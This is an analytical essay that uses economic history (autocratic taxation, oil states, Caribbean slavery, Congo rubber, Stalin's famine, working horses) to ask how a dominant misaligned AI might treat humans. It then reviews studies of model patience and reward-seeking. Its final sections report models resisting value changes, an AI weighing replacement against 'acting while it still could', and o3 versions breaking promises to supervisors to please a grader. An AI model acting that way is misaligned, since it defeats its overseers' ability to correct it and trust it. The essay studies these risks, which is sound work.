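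The explanation that matters most for AI is that autocrats may be unable to collect as much as they would like. Kenny and Winer (2006) found that democracies rely substantially more on personal income tax, and suggested that this could be because the tax depends on voluntary compliance. People may report their income to a government they regard as legitimate but hide it from a ruler they hate. Suppose an autocrat would like to take half of everyone's income, but people would hide most of it at any rate above 20 per cent. His best rate is then about 20 per cent, which looks like moderation in the statistics. A ruler who could see every payment would not face this limit, so low taxes under human autocrats are no reason to expect low taxes under an AI.

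### Income that needs no subjects

Some autocrats tax lightly because they have oil. A well needs only a few thousand workers, many of them foreigners, and its revenue doesn't depend on whether the rest of the population is literate. The rulers of oil states are therefore the closest examples in the statistics of rulers who no longer need most of their people.

*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), by the political scientist Michael Ross, gives the best-known evidence that oil revenue is bad for a ruler's subjects. Using data on 113 states between 1971 and 1997, Ross found that countries that relied more on oil exports were less democratic, and that this held outside the Middle East too. He thought that oil let rulers keep taxes low, so that people made fewer demands, and pay for both favours and police. Growth based on oil also did less than other growth to create the educated workforce that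 tends to want a say in government.

The main weakness of Ross's evidence is that it came mostly from comparing different countries. A badly governed country may rely on oil because it failed to develop any other industry. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), therefore compared countries with their own past, going back to the nineteenth century in some cases. They found that countries generally didn't become less democratic as they came to depend more on oil and minerals, and many of their estimates suggested a slight benefit to democracy. Venezuela, for example, became a democracy in 1958, when it was already one of the world's largest oil exporters.

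Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that Haber and Menaldo's data combine two different periods. Until the 1970s, foreign companies owned most of the oil in poor countries and kept much of the profit. Then governments nationalised it, and the money went to rulers. When Andersen and Ross split the data at that point, oil did make a move to democracy less likely in the later period. Joseph Wright, Erica Frantz and Barbara Geddes (2015) also compared each country with itself over time. They found that oil helped autocracies survive, but mainly by protecting them from rival autocrats rather than from democracy.

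Oil therefore seems more likely to help dictators who control the income stay in power than to turn countries into dictatorships. In oil-producing countries, Papaioannou and van Zanden found no effect of a ruler's years in office on growth, perhaps because the price of oil mattered so much more than anything the ruler did.

Foreign aid is also income that doesn't depend on a ruler's subjects. The political scientist Joseph Wright argued in *To invest or insure?* (2008) that its effect depends on how long the ruler expects to stay in power. A ruler who expects to stay has more reason to spend aid on public goods, while one who fears challengers spends it on repression, buying off opponents and enriching himself. On this view, such income doesn't entirely remove Olson's incentive. But the ruler who expects to stay still gains from economic growth, and he would have less reason to invest in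 people if growth no longer depended on them.

### How a ruler with free income answers a revolt

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith, in *Leader Survival, Revolutions, and the Nature of Government Finance* (2010), explained why the source of a ruler's money should affect how he treats people who might rebel. He can give them more of what they want, or he can take away the things that help them organise, such as newspapers, public meetings and open communications. Businesses need to communicate too, so this kind of repression makes the country produce less.

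Suppose two rulers each have an income of 40. Each can silence the public, which would shrink the economy by a quarter, or calm it with clinics and cheaper food, which would cost him 6. The first ruler's income comes entirely from taxes, so silencing people would lose him 10, and he provides the clinics and food. The second gets 36 from oil and only 4 from taxes, so silencing people would lose him 1, and he does that instead.

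Their data on the survival of leaders broadly fitted this. Rulers with oil, aid or similar income were better able to survive a revolutionary threat by cutting public goods, while those who relied on taxes were more likely to expand them. Oil states differ from others in many ways besides their income, so some of the doubts about Ross's comparison also apply here.

There are also exceptions. Oman began exporting oil in 1967, but in 1970 it still had only three modern schools. That year the sultan's son Qaboos overthrew him during a rebellion in the south. Qaboos fought the rebels, but he also spent oil money on schools, roads and clinics across the country. Father and son had the same oil, and the free income gave both of them a choice. A ruler's own wishes can decide how he uses such income.

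A government that earned most of its income from AI would be in the second ruler's position. A dominant AI would have even less reason to make concessions, because it would have no revolt to fear.

### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine applied this reasoning to AI in a series of essays called *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). They expect income from AI to affect governments and companies the way oil income affects a state that depends on it. Today, a company that wants to grow has to hire people, and a government that wants more revenue needs citizens who earn well. Both therefore have some reason to care whether people are healthy and educated, but they lose that reason once AI can do the work.

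Drago and Laine expect companies to stop hiring beginners first, since AI can do their jobs soonest, and then to replace increasingly senior employees. Governments would come to rely on taxes from a few AI companies, as in the gradual process that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Drago and Laine emphasize the comparison with oil more than Kulveit and colleagues do, which lets us check the argument against what has already happened.

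Norway, the obvious objection, is good evidence that institutions can control free income if they are strong enough before it arrives. For ordinary governments, this may be the most useful lesson in the literature. When Norway found a large oil field in 1969, it was already a settled democracy with honest courts and a working tax system, and its voters could have removed a government that kept the money. It has since become one of the best places in the world to live, with a public fund that invests the oil money for future generations.

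The Gulf monarchies are a harder case for the theory, since their citizens can't vote their rulers out. Kuwait, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates still give citizens free schooling and healthcare, and often well-paid government jobs. Foreigners do most of the work there and have far fewer rights. If rulers looked after people according to what they produced, we would expect foreigners to be treated better than citizens. The citizens are few enough for the rulers to support in comfort, they share their rulers' religion and sometimes their family, and they could cause trouble if they lost these benefits. Equatorial Guinea also has a great deal of oil and a small population, but its rulers have left most of its people poor.

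So oil income allows rulers to neglect people but doesn't force them to. In every case where citizens fared well, something other than the need for their labour protected them, such as elections, kinship, the threat of unrest or a ruler's own ambitions for the country. The objections to *The Intelligence Curse* are therefore good objections for human governments, but they don't apply to a misaligned dominant AI, which would have none of these reasons to protect people.

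The argument is stronger for AI than for oil in one way, because an oil well doesn't compete with teachers or mechanics. Even in a badly run oil state, people's work is still worth something, so a ruler who neglects them gives up some possible revenue. AI that could do the same work would reduce that loss. But many people could own or use AI, whereas oil belongs to whoever controls the ground above it. Drago and Laine want to spread AI widely for that reason, though this would help only as long as people could keep what they owned.

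### Why rulers pay for schools

Mass schooling is one of the most valuable things states have done for ordinary people, and autocrats did much of it. Agustina Paglayan's *The Non-Democratic Roots of Mass Education* (2021) uses data on 109 countries over 200 years. In three quarters of them, most children already had access to primary school before the country became a democracy, and on average democratisation did little to raise enrolment. Rulers and elites must therefore have had reasons other than votes to pay for schools.

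Oded Galor and Omer Moav argue in *Das Human-Kapital* (2006) that factory owners came to support public schooling because industry needed educated workers. Early factories could use workers who couldn't read, but later machines were more productive when run by people who could follow written instructions and do sums. A single owner had little reason to educate workers who might leave for a competitor, but owners as a group gained if taxes paid for everyone's schooling. As evidence, Galor and Moav found that members of the British Parliament from areas where industry needed more skill were more likely to vote for the Education Act of 1902. Religion complicates the result, because the act also gave public money to church schools and many Protestants outside the Church of England strongly opposed it.

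If this is why schools exist, employers' support for them should last as long as machines make skilled people more valuable, and fade once machines have the skills themselves. Employers would not have needed to care about children to support schools, because they needed the skilled adults those children would become.

Philippe Aghion and three co-authors found a military reason for states to invest in education in *Education and Military Rivalry* (2019). They used about 150 years of data on European countries and data on a larger group of countries since the Second World War. States invested more in education when they had a military rival, and democracies responded to such threats more strongly than autocracies did. France, for example, lost a war to Prussia in 1871, which many French people credited to Prussian schoolteachers, and made primary school free and compulsory about ten years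 later. A threat from abroad may also bring nationalism and new taxes, which could lead to more schools even if armies didn't need educated soldiers. To reduce this problem, they also looked at rivalries among a country's neighbours, and the pattern remained.

On this account, a ruler could lose interest in schools if rivals disappeared or if wars no longer depended on educated people. Governments with automated armies would still have rivals, so they would keep investing in whatever won wars, which might be chips and factories. A dominant AI would have no rivals and no need for soldiers.

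In *Education or Indoctrination?* (2022), Paglayan argued that governments expanded schools after violent unrest because they wanted children to learn obedience. Primary schooling grew after civil wars in Europe and Latin America. After the Chilean civil war of 1859, the government built up schooling in the provinces that had rebelled. She found that officials did this to teach respect for authority, not as a concession.

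This motive could outlast the other two, because a ruler may fear people whose work it doesn't need. An AI that wanted stability might keep schools open long after the last human engineer had retired. The schools would probably teach children to stay calm and obey, and would teach reading only if it helped with that. Nineteenth-century governments had few other ways to reach every child. Pupils who learned to read the catechism could go on to read pamphlets, so even schools meant to teach obedience gave people a skill they could use against their rulers. An AI that could watch and talk to everyone directly might get obedience without that risk.

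## Historical cases of coerced and replaceable workers

Even under a harsh ruler, most people could hide some of their income, work slowly or move away. Enslaved people were far less able to do these things. Their owners had power over them close to what a dominant AI would have over humans, and had to decide how much it was worth spending to keep a worker alive.

### Sugar and the price of a replacement

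Slave ships brought more than two million people to Britain's Caribbean colonies, yet according to History in Focus, a history website, only about 700,000 people became free there in 1834. Enslaved people died young and had few children, and one in three new arrivals died within three years. The usual explanation, which Discovering Bristol's *The plantation economy* repeats, is that owners generally found it cheaper to work people to death and buy others than to look after the ones they had.

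John Newton, a slave-ship captain who later campaigned against the slave trade, recalled a planter in Antigua telling him in 1751 that planters there had compared two ways of treating enslaved people. They could give them moderate work and decent food, or drive them until they were useless and then buy more, and they had judged the second way cheaper. Newton published this account 37 years later as part of the campaign, so it is hearsay from a committed witness, but replacing workers can certainly be cheaper than keeping them healthy.

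Suppose, with invented numbers, that a worker earns his owner 10 a year after upkeep and lives for 20 years if treated moderately, but earns 15 a year and lives for 8 years if driven hard. When a replacement costs 40, the owner must set aside 2 a year per worker under moderate treatment and 5 under harsh treatment. He clears 8 with moderate treatment and 10 with harsh treatment, so he drives his workers hard. When a replacement costs 100, he clears 5 with moderate treatment and only 2.5 with harsh treatment. Moderate treatment becomes more profitable once a replacement costs more than about 67, even though the owner's concern for his workers hasn't changed.

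Britain banned the slave trade in 1807, so slave owners could no longer legally buy people from Africa. Abolitionists had expected the ban to force owners to treat enslaved people better, but at first sight it didn't. The enslaved population of the British Caribbean fell from about 776,000 in 1807 to 665,000 in 1834. In Jamaica, the most important sugar colony, deaths exceeded births by a growing margin between 1817 and 1832.

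These totals don't show that the makeup of the enslaved population was changing. Ward (2022), in *Demographic trends in late-slavery Jamaica, 1817-32*, used registers that recorded each person's age and whether they were born in Africa or Jamaica. The last Africans to arrive were growing old, and their deaths raised the total. People born in Jamaica were replacing themselves by the late 1820s, and many more of their infants and young children survived than before. Young children do no useful work for years, so Ward concludes that owners were investing for the long term. They did so even though the campaign for emancipation was growing, and it succeeded much sooner than they expected.

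Other historians think that conditions got worse. Sugar prices were falling, and an owner who expected to lose his workers soon had little reason to spend money on them. There is hardly any direct evidence on workloads, food or punishment, so Ward relies on births, deaths and the number of people who ran away, which held steady in the 1820s. But more babies could have survived while their parents worked harder. The historian B. W. Higman describes how the sudden end of imports left planters with a workforce that no longer matched their ideal, and strained their system for assigning jobs. Women may have suffered most, since owners wanted them both to cut cane and to bear children. About a third of enslaved women in the British Caribbean were still childless at emancipation, down from about half in the mid-eighteenth century. In the United States, the figure was only a tenth.

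Comparing death rates before and after the ban is also misleading, because buying people itself raised the death rate. Suppose an estate of 300 people bought 15 more each year. If a third of the newcomers died within three years, 5 would die each year, or nearly 1.7 per cent of everyone on the estate. Most of those deaths would have stopped when the purchases did, even if the owner treated people as before. In the mid-eighteenth century, deaths in Jamaica probably exceeded births by 2 per cent or more of the enslaved population each year. By about 1830 the gap was around half a per cent. Some of that improvement must have come from the end of new arrivals, although the ageing of the last Africans brought to the island widened the gap.

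Some owners had also changed their policies before 1807. The price of enslaved people rose in the later eighteenth century, and abolition began to look possible. A Jamaican law of 1792 excused women with six living children from hard labour. At the same time, planters were building up their supply of enslaved workers, and in the 1790s British ships carried more than 400,000 Africans across the Atlantic, mostly to the Caribbean. Smith's *Did abolition of the transatlantic slave trade damage enslaved women's health?* uses Mesopotamia, a Jamaican estate, as a case study. The estate's owner stopped buying Africans in 1792 because the trade appalled him, but he still bought workers from neighbouring estates.

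The evidence supports a modest version of the claim about replacement costs. When replacements became expensive, owners did more to keep enslaved people alive, especially children, but the evidence doesn't show how much of the fall in mortality this explains. Higher replacement costs also didn't lead owners to give people more freedom. Thierens (2009), in the newspaper column *History This Week*, describes how fiercely owners opposed even a register of the people they held. In the United States, which banned the import of enslaved people in 1808, the enslaved population more than tripled between 1810 and 1860 through births alone. Slaveholders there had an obvious interest in healthy children, but they also moved about a million people from the older states to new cotton land and sold many of them away from their families.

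### Why scarce workers may not be free workers

In a free market, scarce workers can demand higher pay. *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom*, by the economist Evsey Domar (1970), explains why scarcity can instead lead the powerful to force workers to stay. Where good land is free for anyone to farm, nobody will work for a landlord for less than he could earn on his own, so the landlord gets no rent. Domar concluded that free land, free peasants and landowners who do no work can't all exist together. Russia conquered vast new lands in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, and when peasants began to leave for them, the state bound peasants to their lords.

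According to Domar, owning a worker is worth the difference between what the worker produces and his upkeep. If wages have fallen to subsistence because there are too many people for the land, a landlord gains nothing by owning anyone. He can hire people for what it would cost to feed them, and he doesn't have to feed them when he has no work for them.

Domar knew that labor scarcity didn't always have this effect. The Black Death killed at least a third of western Europe's population, and lords tried to hold down wages and stop peasants from leaving, but serfdom there eventually faded. Daron Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky's *The Economics of Labor Coercion* (2011) presents a model in which scarcity can either increase or reduce coercion.

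In the model, an employer offers a worker a reward for success and can also pay for guards, who make refusing the job more painful. The worse it is to refuse, the smaller the reward he has to offer. Because he pays the reward only when the work succeeds, guards save him the most when he is getting a lot of effort out of the worker. Scarce labour raises the price of what people make, so the employer wants more effort and uses more force to get it. But scarcity can also give workers somewhere better to go, such as a town that takes in runaway serfs. High effort then becomes expensive to obtain, so the employer settles for less effort and guards are worth less to him. Force makes people work harder in this model, but it always lowers the combined welfare of workers and employers.

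The conditions would favour coercion if a dominant AI needed human work. The work would be valuable, people would have no other territory to escape to, and guarding them would probably take few resources. The AI might feed them and treat their illnesses carefully while allowing them no choice about what they did. If their work later became worth less than their upkeep, the AI would have no reason to hold or feed them, and they could not hope to find some land, as an enslaved person whom nobody wanted to own could.

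### Rubber in the Congo

King Leopold II of Belgium held the Congo Free State as his personal colony from 1885 to 1908. In 1892, soon after the invention of the pneumatic tyre created a huge demand for rubber, he gave two companies the right to collect it in two northern river basins. Lowes and Montero report in *Concessions, Violence, and Indirect Rule* that the contracts ran for 30 and 50 years and that Leopold was the majority stakeholder in both companies. In Olson's theory, a ruler with such a large stake and so much time would have kept his workers alive.

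The companies sent one or two European agents to each post, who counted the men in the surrounding villages and set a quota of about 4 kilograms of dried rubber per man every two weeks. In one area, men spent around 10 days out of every 14 in the forest trying to meet it. The companies recruited armed sentries from elsewhere so that they would be willing to hurt the villagers. These sentries whipped, imprisoned or killed those who fell short, and held their families for ransom. Soldiers had to produce a human hand for each bullet they used. Nobody had time to tend the fields, so people went hungry and caught diseases more easily. By one estimate, 10 million people, half the population of the whole Congo, died between 1880 and 1920, but this number is very uncertain because there was no census at the start.

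Part of the explanation is that the agents' pay depended on how much rubber they collected, so an agent gained from this month's rubber and lost nothing if the village was empty ten years later. Leopold had the large stake in the Congo, but he never visited it, and his agents decided how to treat the people there. A dominant AI that ruled through subordinate systems could have the same problem if it rewarded them only for output, although it could surely watch them more closely than Leopold watched his agents from Brussels.

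The companies also had a reason to hurry, because the rubber came from a delicate vine that collectors easily damaged, and the Congo would soon face competition from plantations in Asia and South America. A kilogram collected in 1900 would therefore be worth more than one left for 1915. By 1905 the vines were nearly exhausted, and in 1906 the companies left, after 14 years. Despite their long contracts, they had behaved like the ruler with a brief tenure whom Olson described. They had wanted the villagers for access to the vines, and had no use for people who could no longer find rubber.

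Lowes and Montero also measured the companies' long-term effects. The borders followed river basins in areas Europeans had hardly explored, so villages just inside and just outside were probably much alike before 1892. More than a century later, people just inside have about 1.4 fewer years of schooling and are roughly 26 per cent poorer. Village chiefs there are 35 percentage points less likely to have been elected, and they do less to maintain roads and schools, perhaps because the companies had replaced uncooperative chiefs with men who would enforce the quotas. People whose families come from inside the borders are also more trusting and more willing to share, which may have developed as a way to cope with leaders who didn't protect them. The effects are smaller at the edges of most other Congolese river basins, so the basins themselves are unlikely to explain the difference.

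The brutality continued after the Belgian state replaced the previous ruler and promised a clean break. *After Red Rubber* documents violence by concession companies, soldiers and an official in one forest district between 1908 and 1914.

### Sugar in Java

Forced labour had quite different long-term effects in Java. From 1830, under the Cultivation System, the Dutch colonial government made villages grow export crops and built a network of factories to process sugar cane. Dell and Olken (2017), in *The Development Effects of the Extractive Colonial Economy*, compared the areas around these factories with nearby places that would have suited a factory equally well. Today the areas near the old factories have more industry, better infrastructure, and richer, better-educated residents. Villages that had to grow cane also had more schools than similar villages just outside a factory's catchment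 area, both in colonial times and now.

The Dutch invested because they couldn't extract sugar without investing, and they were not obviously kinder or more patient than Leopold. Sugar needs far more equipment than wild rubber. Cane is heavy and starts to spoil soon after harvest, so growers need a mill close by and a road or railway to take the sugar to port. Rubber collectors needed only a forest and a basket. Lowes and Montero stress that the Congo companies didn't need to train anyone or build roads, since rivers already connected their territory.

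Dell and Olken compare places within Java, so their results cannot show that the Javanese gained from Dutch rule overall. They also measure effects on later generations. The forced labour seems to have harmed the health of the people who did it. Pim de Zwart, Daniel Gallardo-Albarrán and Auke Rijpma (2022), in *The Demographic Effects of Colonialism*, found that death rates were higher where and when the system demanded more labour. They estimate that mortality in Java would have been 10 to 30 per cent higher by the late 1870s if the Dutch had not dismantled the system.

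A dominant AI would presumably build far better roads and power stations than the Dutch did in Java. Java's population could keep using what the Dutch built because the Dutch eventually left and people still lived there. If the AI stayed, people would benefit only to the extent that it let them use what it had built.

### How Stalin took more than a tax could

Olson's *Power and Prosperity* (2000) argues that Stalin was a stationary bandit who found a way around the limit on taxation, taking a far larger share than ordinary taxes could have raised. He nationalised industry, so all its profits went to the state. He then set wages and prices so that workers paid a very heavy hidden tax on their basic output and a much lighter one on anything extra, as Woodruff (2001) explains in a review of the book.

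Suppose, with invented numbers, that a worker produces 10 an hour and needs 30 a day to live. Under Stalin's system, the state takes 50 of the 80 he produces in eight hours but lets him keep 9 of the 10 he produces in each extra hour. An ordinary income tax would need a rate of 62.5 per cent to collect the same 50, and he would keep only 3.75 from each extra hour. Stalin's system leaves him poor enough to need the overtime and lets him keep enough of what he produces to make it worthwhile. This system resembles the lump-sum tax in the invented country, which took nearly everything without discouraging work.

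The Mises Review's *New Light on Socialism* (2000) quotes Olson on how the Soviet state paid skilled people. Their basic pay was almost the same as an unskilled worker's, so the state took most of the value of their ability, and it used bonuses to get them to apply it. The economist Abram Bergson estimated that the government moved nearly 30 per cent of national output from private consumption to investment and its own purchases between 1928 and 1937. The state also used threats to make people work. From 1940, for example, leaving a job without permission was a crime.

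In his review of *Power and Prosperity*, Robert Higgs calls Olson's Soviet chapters "astonishingly ill-informed" and denies that central planning ever succeeded economically, because without real prices planners couldn't know what was worth making. This criticism is serious if success means giving consumers what they want, but it matters less to a ruler who wants tanks and steel, and would matter less still to an AI whose goal was to make paperclips. Olson thought the system decayed as managers and workers learned to collude and hide information from the planners. That would be harder under an AI that could monitor every factory.

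Olson believed that no government could tax in this way while applying the same laws to everyone. Woodruff finds the account of Stalin's wages convincing but shows that this belief is wrong. A tax on food falls most heavily on the first part of a poor person's income, and American social security tax stops above a certain salary. A dominant AI would therefore need only control over prices to copy the system, not a police state.

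### The famine of 1932–33

Stalin's treatment of the peasants is much harder to reconcile with an encompassing interest. Between 5 and 10.8 million people died in the Soviet famine of 1932–33. Many were farmers, and farming had recently made up around 40 per cent of the country's economy. Because the government had exaggerated the published harvest figures, Markevich, Naumenko and Qian (2024) used reports it had kept secret to reconstruct harvests in *The Causes of Ukrainian Famine Mortality, 1932-33*.

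| Ukraine | Grain harvest (million tons) | Taken by the state (million tons) | Share taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 23.2 | 7.7 | 33% |
| 1931 | 16.8 | 7.3 | 43% |
| 1932 | 9.1 | 4.2 | 46% |

As harvests fell, the Soviet state took less grain but a larger share of the crop. In 1932 it left rural Ukrainians about 0.5 kilograms of grain each per day, but they needed nearly 0.8. If Ukraine had kept its harvest, there would have been just enough for its villages and towns. The other Soviet republics had grown enough to feed themselves, so the state didn't have to take Ukrainian grain to prevent famine elsewhere. In January 1933 the state closed Ukraine's borders to stop peasants from leaving.

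Markevich and colleagues found that among provinces with equal harvests per person, more people died where a larger share of the population was ethnically Ukrainian. The same pattern held in Russia and Belarus. Harvests themselves did not predict deaths, which is evidence against some historians' argument that Ukrainians suffered so much because they happened to live in farming regions with bad weather. The state also took more grain from Ukrainian areas than from other equally productive areas. Markevich and colleagues estimate that famine deaths in Ukraine would have been 92 per cent lower if Ukrainians had died at the same rate as other people.

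The state had meant to leave peasants enough food to work productively, which would have been in its interest under Olson's theory. The reason it abandoned this plan is less certain, and Markevich and colleagues call their explanation speculative. They suggest that the government wanted to control agriculture and saw Ukrainians, who had a strong national identity and resisted collective farms more than others did, as the main obstacle. Stalin wrote in August 1932 that the government "could lose Ukraine". He may also have believed that peasants were hiding grain, since farmers and local officials both had reasons to misreport the harvest.

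About ten years earlier, Soviet peasants had tried the defence that protects people in Thompson's fourth game, refusing to produce what a bandit would take. During the civil war the government seized their surplus grain, and by 1921 they were sowing 35 per cent less land than in 1916. The smaller harvests contributed to a famine that killed about five million people, but the government was still weak, and they also helped force Lenin to let peasants sell their grain again. By 1932 the state had collective farms and firmer control of the countryside, and it responded to resistance by seizing other food as well.

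Stalin lost surprisingly little by letting so many producers die. Grain output in the worst-affected areas had recovered by 1936, although the rural population there still hadn't by 1939. From 1933 the government sent many more tractors to those areas, apparently to make up for the missing workers. The tractors reduced the government's losses from the deaths, though there's no evidence that it had planned to replace people with them.

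A dominant AI would have no rebellion to fear and would probably know how much grain there was, which makes a famine like the one under Stalin less likely. But that famine is strong evidence that a ruler with a large stake in output will not always protect the people who produce it, because he may give up several years of harvests for something he values more.

### Working horses

All of these rulers needed some human workers, so the closest historical example of complete replacement comes from animals. Matthew Lowenstein, a historian at the Hoover Institution, uses the decline of the working horse to argue that people could prosper alongside AI for a long time and then become useless to it. The number of horses and similar animals in the United States fell from more than 25 million in 1920 to roughly 3 million by 1970.

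Early machines increased the demand for horses. In the nineteenth century, some people predicted that railways, canals or even bicycles would make horses obsolete. Railways did replace them on long journeys, but the economy grew so much that it needed more horses than before to carry goods to and from the stations. Horses became obsolete only when machines could do nearly everything they did. Even then it took decades, because farmers needed combine harvesters, lorries and decent roads before they could give up their horses.

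Farmers had a reason to get rid of horses even if they liked them. Growing feed took up roughly a fifth to a quarter of American cropland, and a farmer with a tractor could use that land for crops to sell. Many stopped breeding horses and let the old ones work until they died. Others sold theirs for slaughter, and from the early 1920s a company in Illinois canned horse meat as dog food. The United States still has several million horses, mostly because people enjoy riding, racing or owning them. A misaligned AI wouldn't be fond of us, whereas people were fond of horses but, as Lowenstein points out, not fond enough to keep setting aside that much land for them.

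The comparison with horses is strongest on upkeep. Like the zinc miner whose field could power machines, horses had to do enough work to justify the resources that kept them alive. Their decline also shows that a population can collapse within a human lifetime mainly because its owners stop replacing those that die.

The comparison with horses fails in other respects. Horses never owned property, voted or joined unions, and they had no say in whether anyone built tractors. People can still decide what kinds of AI to build, but a dominant AI could take away that choice, along with their votes and property rights. People would still be more adaptable than horses, which could do little except pull and carry, because a person who loses one job can learn another. That would protect people for as long as some job was still worth their upkeep.

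## What AI systems show so far about patience, aims and dependence on people

No AI system today is dominant. Developers regularly retrain and withdraw their models, rivals take their customers, and courts can fine the companies that run them. We therefore can't learn from present systems how a dominant AI would treat people, but we can learn something about the conditions in Olson's argument: how patient AI systems are, how long they can expect to keep their position, what they aim for, and how far they depend on human work to get it.

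### Money now or money later

The usual way to measure patience is to offer a choice between a smaller sum now and a larger one later. In *EconEvals*, Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2025) asked 16 language models to choose on a user's behalf between 100 dollars immediately and a larger amount after a month, six months, a year or five years. They raised the later amount in small steps, asked each question 20 times and swapped the order of the options half the time. The point at which a model began to prefer waiting implies an interest rate. These rates ranged from 3.8 per cent a year for GPT-5 mini to 11.4 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and nearly all the models were fairly consistent.

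The rates correspond to discount factors between about 0.89 and 0.96. Thompson's AI needed a factor of only 0.67 to prefer taxing people, so all of these models would be patient enough to prefer it too. The most patient models are close to the factor at which the AI in the earlier illustration replaced its subjects with machines.

However, the models were choosing for somebody else, and 4 to 11 per cent is roughly what savings and investments have paid. A model could answer as a sensible financial adviser would without any preference about when things happen.

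In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave language models a questionnaire that psychologists use with people. It has 27 choices, such as 54 dollars today or 55 dollars in 117 days, and the answers yield a discount rate k. A sum A that arrives after D days is worth A / (1 + kD) today, so a lower k means more patience. The models' rates were three to eight times lower than the rate of about 0.013 in human comparison groups.

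Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, gave the questionnaire to seven newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6. Each model's median k was between 0.0003 and 0.006. These values are patient by human standards, but k is a daily rate. At 0.0003, a dollar that arrives in a year is worth about 90 cents today. At 0.006, it is worth 31 cents, far below Thompson's 0.67. The longest delay in the questionnaire is about six months, so these yearly figures are rough extrapolations. Still, a model could be more patient than most people but too impatient for Thompson's argument to work.

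The answers also change with the wording. When Ozer and Nti added a sentence about being under pressure, k rose 2.8-fold on average, though it hardly changed in three of the seven models. When the same sentence came in a follow-up, after the model had answered, k rose 12.6-fold. For a model with a k of 0.0003, a rise that large would cut the present value of a dollar due in a year from 90 cents to 42. Ozer and Nti think a model treats a repeated question as a request for a different answer, and they doubt that the models lost self-control.

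Other experiments also found unstable preferences. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues told 12 models to be either future-oriented or present-oriented. Only two, DeepSeek-reasoner and grok-3-mini, shifted by nearly as much as the test allowed, and GPT-4o shifted in the opposite direction to its instructions. The same two models favoured later rewards when told to act as a finance minister, and earlier ones when told to imagine living through a disaster. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most models didn't show the basic pattern of waiting more readily when the reward was larger or the delay shorter.

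Fish and colleagues found that changing the wording made no significant difference, but they changed only the user's name, which is a much smaller change than a new role or a remark about pressure. *Large language models exhibit human-like sensitivity to framing manipulations* reports that models respond to the framing of such choices much as people do, so this kind of instability isn't unique to machines.

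How a model's discount rate changes with delay may matter as much as how high the rate is. *Utility Engineering* (2025) found that hyperbolic discounting, the formula behind the questionnaire, fitted GPT-4o's choices closely, while a constant discount factor, which Thompson assumes, fitted them poorly. The hyperbolic formula also fitted larger models better than smaller ones.

Hyperbolic discounters are impatient about the near future and much more patient about the distant future. Suppose an AI discounts this way, with a k of 0.25 a year. Offered 100 now or 120 in a year, it takes the 100, because the 120 is worth only 96 to it. Offered 100 in ten years or 120 in eleven, it prefers to wait, because they are worth 28.6 and 32 to it now. But after ten years it faces the first choice again and takes the 100. Its promises would be even less reliable than those of Olson's autocrats, because it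 could fully intend to leave people's property alone from the next decade onwards and then seize it when the time came.

Developers may be able to adjust a model's patience directly. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found the parts of a small model, Qwen3-4B, that handle choices over time. Altering the activity there multiplied the odds of a long-term answer relative to a short-term one by about 3.4. *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2026) applies the same technique to advice about taking money now or later. If the technique also works on much larger models, developers would partly choose how patient an AI is, at least until the AI was strong enough to stop them.

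### Patience without a future

None of these questions measures how long a model expects to last, because they presuppose that someone will be there to receive the later payment. Companies often replace a model within a year or two, and Google had withdrawn Gemini 1.5 Pro before Fish and colleagues could run all their tests on it. A model with an even chance of losing its position within a year has an effective discount factor below one half, however patient its answers about money are.

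Capable models take deadlines into account. Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave 30 models a choice between 20,000 dollars in six months and at least 100,000 dollars in ten years. In some versions the user's deadline was between one and five years away, so only the smaller sum could arrive in time. In those versions, the strongest models chose the smaller sum at least 95 per cent of the time, while Qwen3-4B chose the larger sum about half the time, even though it would arrive too late. Some apparent patience in weaker models may just be a failure to account for the deadline. A stronger model could presumably reason the same way about its own retirement date, though the experiment didn't test this.

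Whether retirement shortens a model's horizon also depends on its aims. Like a king with an heir, an AI that aimed to make paperclips would lose little by being replaced if its successor had the same aim, but a great deal if its successor had a different one. *Utility Engineering* found that larger models were less willing, in their stated preferences, to have their values changed. Those models might therefore regard an ordinary upgrade as the end of their horizon.

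In 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights (the numbers that make up a model) of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. This protects a model from deletion, but Anthropic can still retire it, and a retired model would lose any power it had while in use.

An AI would have to worry about its developers replacing it until it became dominant. Before then, a powerful AI might have to choose between accepting its replacement and acting while it still could.

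### An AI that wants a high score

Olson's ruler wants revenue, so he gains whenever his subjects produce more. Current training may not give AI systems such an aim. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, a grader (usually another program) scores the attempts, and training makes the behavior that earned high scores more likely. A model might learn to aim at doing the task or at getting a high score. As long as the grader rewards the right things, these aims are hard to tell apart.

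Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for reward-seeking by changing what a model believed about its grader. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run without safety training, and trained two copies of each version on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while company leaders preferred honesty. In the other's, these preferences were reversed. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

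| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version depended far more on what it thought the grader wanted. Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend in 14 coding tests about harmless matters of style, such as which quotation marks to use. As training went on, the model sided more often with the grader against users or developers. Its behaviour changed comparatively little when the documents described a conflict between two parties other than the grader. This makes it less likely that the later versions were just better at absorbing documents.

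The result may not hold for every model. The versions of o3 had not been through the safety training that normally comes before release. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo's training may have been too light to produce it, but the failed replication is a good reason not to assume that all reinforcement learning does.

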